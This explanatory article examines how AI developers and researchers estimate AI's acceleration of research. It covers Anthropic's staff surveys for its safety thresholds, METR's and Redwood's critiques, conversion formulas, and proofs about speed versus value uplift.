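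All of these trials also studied people with little training. A trained biologist already has the manual skills and can recognise a bad suggestion, so the obstacles that limited the novices might not apply. But experts may also need less help, as with the experienced programmers in METR's first trial. Results from novices can't show which is true. A developer mainly worried about a small group that includes one capable scientist should recruit such people and test whether AI helps them finish work they otherwise wouldn't.

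## What staff surveys can show about AI speeding up AI research

AI developers also want to know how much AI speeds up their own research. If each model helps to build the next one sooner, AI could advance faster than the tests and safeguards meant to keep it safe. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this speedup, which the company explained in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model's abilities and risks. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's whole research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's own contribution dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

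A randomised trial is the obvious way to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, but trials take months, and METR's second experiment gave no reliable estimate because many programmers would not work without AI. Tests of a model working alone are quicker, but recent models have passed most of Anthropic's, so passing them no longer shows how far a model is from the threshold. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic argued that building a representative set of research tasks could take more resources and work less well than measuring AI's effect on its own staff, so it surveyed them.

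### The surveys in Anthropic's system cards

| Model | Who answered | Reported productivity, compared with no AI help | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | Median 2 times, mean 3.2 times | None said yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff from a wider range of jobs | Median 2 times, mean 2.5 times | 5 of 16 said yes or probably within three months, before follow-up |
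| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 staff on replacement, 130 on productivity | Geometric mean about 4 times | 1 of 18 said yes, and 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months |

These figures don't show a trend, because both the respondents and the type of average changed between surveys. For example, three answers of 2, 2 and 16 have a median of 2, a geometric mean of 4 and an ordinary mean of 6.7. The mean fell from the first Opus model to the second, and Anthropic noted that earlier surveys had focused on the most enthusiastic users.

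The choice of average could also have changed a decision about Opus 4.5. Staff spent over two hours trying the model on their own work. Anthropic's threshold at the time was full automation of an entry-level researcher's job. It would rule out that the model had reached this threshold if fewer than half of the staff thought the model could do this and their median productivity boost was below three times. The median was 2, but the mean was 3.2, which would have been above the limit.

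Anthropic's decision about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on the survey. The 16 respondents judged whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely", concluded that they had been judging a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the result as 0 of 16.

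METR, which saw the questions, criticised Anthropic's staff survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same reassuring result. The questionnaire also described its purpose as ruling the threshold in or out, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more danger, so the follow-up could lower the number of such answers but not raise it. One of the five people it followed up with still never directly answered the question.

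METR still agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of automated research. It also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without completely replacing anyone, for example if people chose the direction of research while AI did all the experiments.

Social pressure is another concern. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in the staff survey. The pressure could bias different answers in different directions, since staff have a reason to say a model can't replace a researcher if they want to release it, and to say it makes them productive if they are proud of it. Anonymity might help, but Anthropic asked for respondents' names in the first question of an earlier questionnaire,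 its 2025 *Claude at Work Survey*. Staff said in that survey that they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic relied less on surveys for Mythos Preview. It did not follow up with the five people who thought replacement was possible or fairly likely, although it suspected that talking to them would have lowered the number. It based its decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with staff and on watching them use the model.

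Anthropic also checked several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. The contributions were real, but they were smaller than people first thought, or different from what they first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Because Anthropic checked only positive claims, it could not have found contributions that staff had overlooked. These checks are still better evidence than the productivity poll, because someone looked at the work.

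The conclusion was the same for later models. In June 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers in capability, and METR's external testing was consistent with this. In July Anthropic reported that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration either.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Staff who are four times as productive may not make AI progress four times as fast, because they also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not give them more of it. Anthropic estimated that the fourfold gain its staff reported for Mythos Preview made overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would take a gain about ten times larger.

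*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, disputed both the survey figure and the conversion. It criticised Anthropic for not explaining what "productivity uplift" meant, although the company gave more detail in its later card for Claude Opus 4.7. A fourfold gain could mean that AI helps as much as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. It could also mean that AI helps as much as having four times as many staff, which is worth much less because people have to coordinate. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

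Redwood's own low-confidence guess was that AI was worth about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast. To convert such a figure into research progress, it used a simple formula:

research progress = (researcher speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If researchers work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast (⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓).

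The exponents are guesses. Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible for researcher speed, and over that range a fourfold speed-up makes overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Even a perfectly accurate survey could therefore leave a developer unsure whether it had crossed the threshold. The table shows how much the published conversions differ.

| Source of the estimate | Researcher speed-up needed to double the pace |
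|---|---|
| Thomas Kwa of METR, counting research progress only | About 3.5 times |
| Redwood Research | About 5.3 times |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood understands its model | About 8 times |
| Anthropic, if its poll measured researcher speed | About 40 times |

Anthropic has the best data on its own research, but it has not published the calculation behind its estimate. Redwood suspects that poll respondents gave their general impression of how useful AI was. If so, an answer of 40 would not mean that researchers were working 40 times as fast.

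### METR's survey of technical workers

METR ran a larger survey between February and April 2026. The 349 respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, PhD students, founders and managers. METR asked them how much faster AI made their work and how much it increased the value of what they produced. The median answers were 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording.

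Staff answered three questions about value. The first was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third was what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. It was meant to mirror the first, so someone who would have needed two months should also say that they would have produced half the value in one. Answers to the first and third questions were noticeably inconsistent, which suggests that people found them hard.

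Respondents' median estimates of their value gain were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. The programmers in METR's first trial also believed in early 2025 that AI was giving them a gain of about the size of the March 2025 median, and they were wrong by about 40 percentage points. The match shows only that the two groups held similar beliefs.

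The sample was not random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. A low response rate introduces little bias if the people who reply are typical, but heavy AI users may be keener to talk about AI. Suppose 10% of the people emailed are heavy users with a gain of 3x and the rest have a gain of 1.2x, for an average of 1.38x. If heavy users are five times as likely to reply, the average among respondents is 1.84x.

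METR's staff reported lower value gains than any other group. They knew about the trial in which programmers had misjudged how much AI helped them, and METR tentatively thinks this made their answers more accurate. But they might equally have overcorrected, or AI might help less in their jobs.

Examining respondents' work is more informative than comparing their answers. METR reviewed seven respondents who had given at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. It was somewhat suspicious of two more. It believed that a fifth had AI agents doing a lot of productive work, although this probably raised the quantity of work more than its value. The other two had not given enough detail to judge. Seven extreme cases are weak evidence about the typical respondent, but they suggest that the highest answers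 should count for less.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. This happens to match the lowest of the value estimates, since someone whose output is 1.4 times as valuable with AI would lose about 29% of that value without it (1 − 1 ÷ 1.4). If AI doubled the value of their output, the loss would be 50%.

The match is weak evidence that AI is worth this much. Nobody had to give up any pay, and some people named more than their whole salary, which METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate from their employer and location. Employers also get most of the benefit of better work, so the pay a worker would give up need not reflect its value. METR suggests that a future survey could take AI away from some respondents for a month, or ask what the employer would pay. It also suggests asking about other work tools, to see whether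 people give similarly large answers about software they have had for years.

### Speed and value

People can report that AI makes them three times as fast but less than twice as valuable without contradicting themselves. Like the programmer in the earlier example who began making small charts, they may be doing tasks that were not worth the time before AI. METR defines the three kinds of uplift mentioned there as ratios:

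- uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with AI
- uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with AI
- uplift in value = value of a day's work with AI ÷ value of a day's work without AI

Old tasks are the ones a person would do in a day without AI, and new tasks are the ones they choose with it. Suppose an engineer works eight hours a day. Without AI, each document or code change takes an hour, and they do four of each. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents, so they now do four documents and eight code changes. Value in this example is the geometric mean, √(documents × code changes), which for a given total is higher when the two numbers are closer.

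| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 8 hours ÷ 6 hours | +33% |
| Value | √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) | +41% |
| New tasks | 12 hours ÷ 8 hours | +50% |

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that under certain assumptions the three measures always come in this order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The proof compares the mix of tasks the engineer chose with other mixes they could have chosen. With AI, the old tasks take six hours, so in eight hours the engineer could do a third more of each and produce a third more value. They chose a different mix, which must be worth at least as much, so value rises by at least 33%. Without AI, the new tasks would take 12 hours, so in eight hours the engineer could have done two thirds of each and produced two thirds of their value. They chose the old mix instead, so it must have been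 worth at least that much. The new mix is therefore worth at most 50% more than the old one.

If the engineer in this example says that today's work would have taken 50% longer without AI, timing the work would confirm it, but the work is only 41% more valuable. Better memory or more careful timing would not close this gap, because the answer is already correct and the question is about speed rather than value.

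The gap grows as AI makes some tasks much faster. If a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and documents still take an hour, the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. An engineer could then accurately say that AI made them three times as fast, even though they produced only 2.2 times as much value.

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because AI has made it quick. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Even if AI didn't help with anything else, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without it, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast. But they never thought a website was worth three weeks of work, so it probably added little value.

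Cunningham (2025) pointed out that results from randomised trials like METR's become harder to interpret over time as AI changes which tasks people choose. A programmer who has an even chance of getting AI for each task will probably list a mixture of old and new tasks. The measured time saving is correct for that list, but it may not equal the gain in value.

### When the order can change

Cunningham and Whitfill assume that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time to produce as much value as possible. Trials suggest that people often don't know the speedup. Suppose that, in the earlier example, AI halves the time documents take and doesn't speed up code changes, but the engineer believes the opposite. The engineer spends seven hours on code changes and one on documents, finishing seven changes and two documents. The uplift is still 33% on old tasks but only 13%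 on new tasks, and the value of the engineer's work falls by 6%. The engineer could therefore accurately report saving time while producing less value.

METR lists other reasons the order might change. People may spend time on AI now because they expect to get better at using it, and employers find it hard to reward exactly the work they value. There is also no standard way of dividing work into tasks.

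The proof also assumes that doing twice as much of everything produces twice as much value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's economists for their assumptions about how value depends on the work done. The economists accepted that the assumptions were simplifications but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader ones.

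The assumption about doubling does matter if value has its own natural unit, such as money. Suppose that extra work is worth less and less, so that the engineer's output is worth the square root of the earlier figure. Value then rises by only 19%, which is less than the 33% uplift on old tasks. The uplift in value is again the larger of the two if it is measured by how much longer the engineer would need without AI to produce equally valuable work. In this example, the engineer would need 41% longer, whether or not extra work is worth less. METR's survey question about months of work is close to this measure, so it may be a better guide than asking by what percentage value rose.

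Cunningham and Whitfill also prove a version without the assumption about doubling. It assumes instead that people value free time at a constant rate, and the total gain then lies between the hours AI saves on the old tasks and the hours it saves on the new ones. In both versions, the survey answer on speed is an upper limit on value only if people choose their tasks well.

### Estimates from code and other records

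Company records can't exaggerate in the way people do, but researchers still need assumptions to turn them into an estimate of productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa used this figure in July 2026 to estimate how much faster the company's researchers were working overall. If they used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with code, a standard economic model gives:

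researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The answer barely changes with the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily code can replace other research work.

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed to explain the extra code | Time spent coding with AI | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
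| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers will spend less time coding once they have enough code. They would then write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would also free up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement, they will spend most of their day coding, and a smaller speed-up would be enough to produce the same output.

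This depends on researchers using the time they save productively. In Demirer and colleagues' simplified formula, given earlier, human effort stays fixed, and eight times as much code raises finished output by only 26%. Kwa's model also treats each new line as equal to an old one. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, its real increase in code is 4.4-fold rather than eightfold, and a version of Kwa's model that separates important from less important code gives a researcher speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1.

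Kwa's central estimate is a researcher speed-up of about 2.5 times. His colleague Nate Rush thinks the increase in useful code could be closer to 2.5 times than to eight, because AI code is longer and much of it has little value. With that lower figure, the simple formula gives a researcher speed-up of only 1.6 times. Kwa's estimate is useful because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but Anthropic would have to check a sample of its code for length and usefulness before anyone could use the estimate to tell whether the speed-up is above or below two.

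Chat records have a similar problem. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimate that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it makes this work about five times as fast. METR suspects that the estimate is too high because people bring Claude the tasks it helps with most. Windfall Trust is less convinced that it is too high, since the job categories are already narrow and chatbots can do whole tasks such as translation.

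Developers can't easily work out the speed-up from tests of AI agents either. Researchers often summarise these tests with a time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over, because an agent that fails half as often may fail in ways that take longer to fix. To convert a horizon into a speed-up, researchers would need to know how long people spend prompting, waiting and checking, which they could get from software logs or screen recordings.

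### Whom to ask and how

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and define value carefully. It also recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, since they see many people's work and already decide whether AI is worth its cost. Their answers should depend less on personal experience with the tool, though managers who chose the tool may want it to look successful. METR did not test whether managers are more accurate.

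Redwood Research cares less about an unbiased sample than about finding employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting. Such people are less likely to confuse speed with value, but they may share strong views about how fast AI is advancing. A company could survey both these employees and a random sample of staff, and publish the results separately. It should also publish the exact question and how long people spent on it, as Redwood asks, or let an outside organisation run the survey.

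METR's respondents complained that its questionnaire was too long, so a shorter one might get more careful answers. METR also wants to survey the same people again, and in 2027 it could compare what they report with their earlier forecast of a 2.5-fold value gain. If the two matched, that would show only that people's beliefs are consistent. A company that surveys its staff every year should therefore also have someone examine a random sample of the work that staff say AI made possible.
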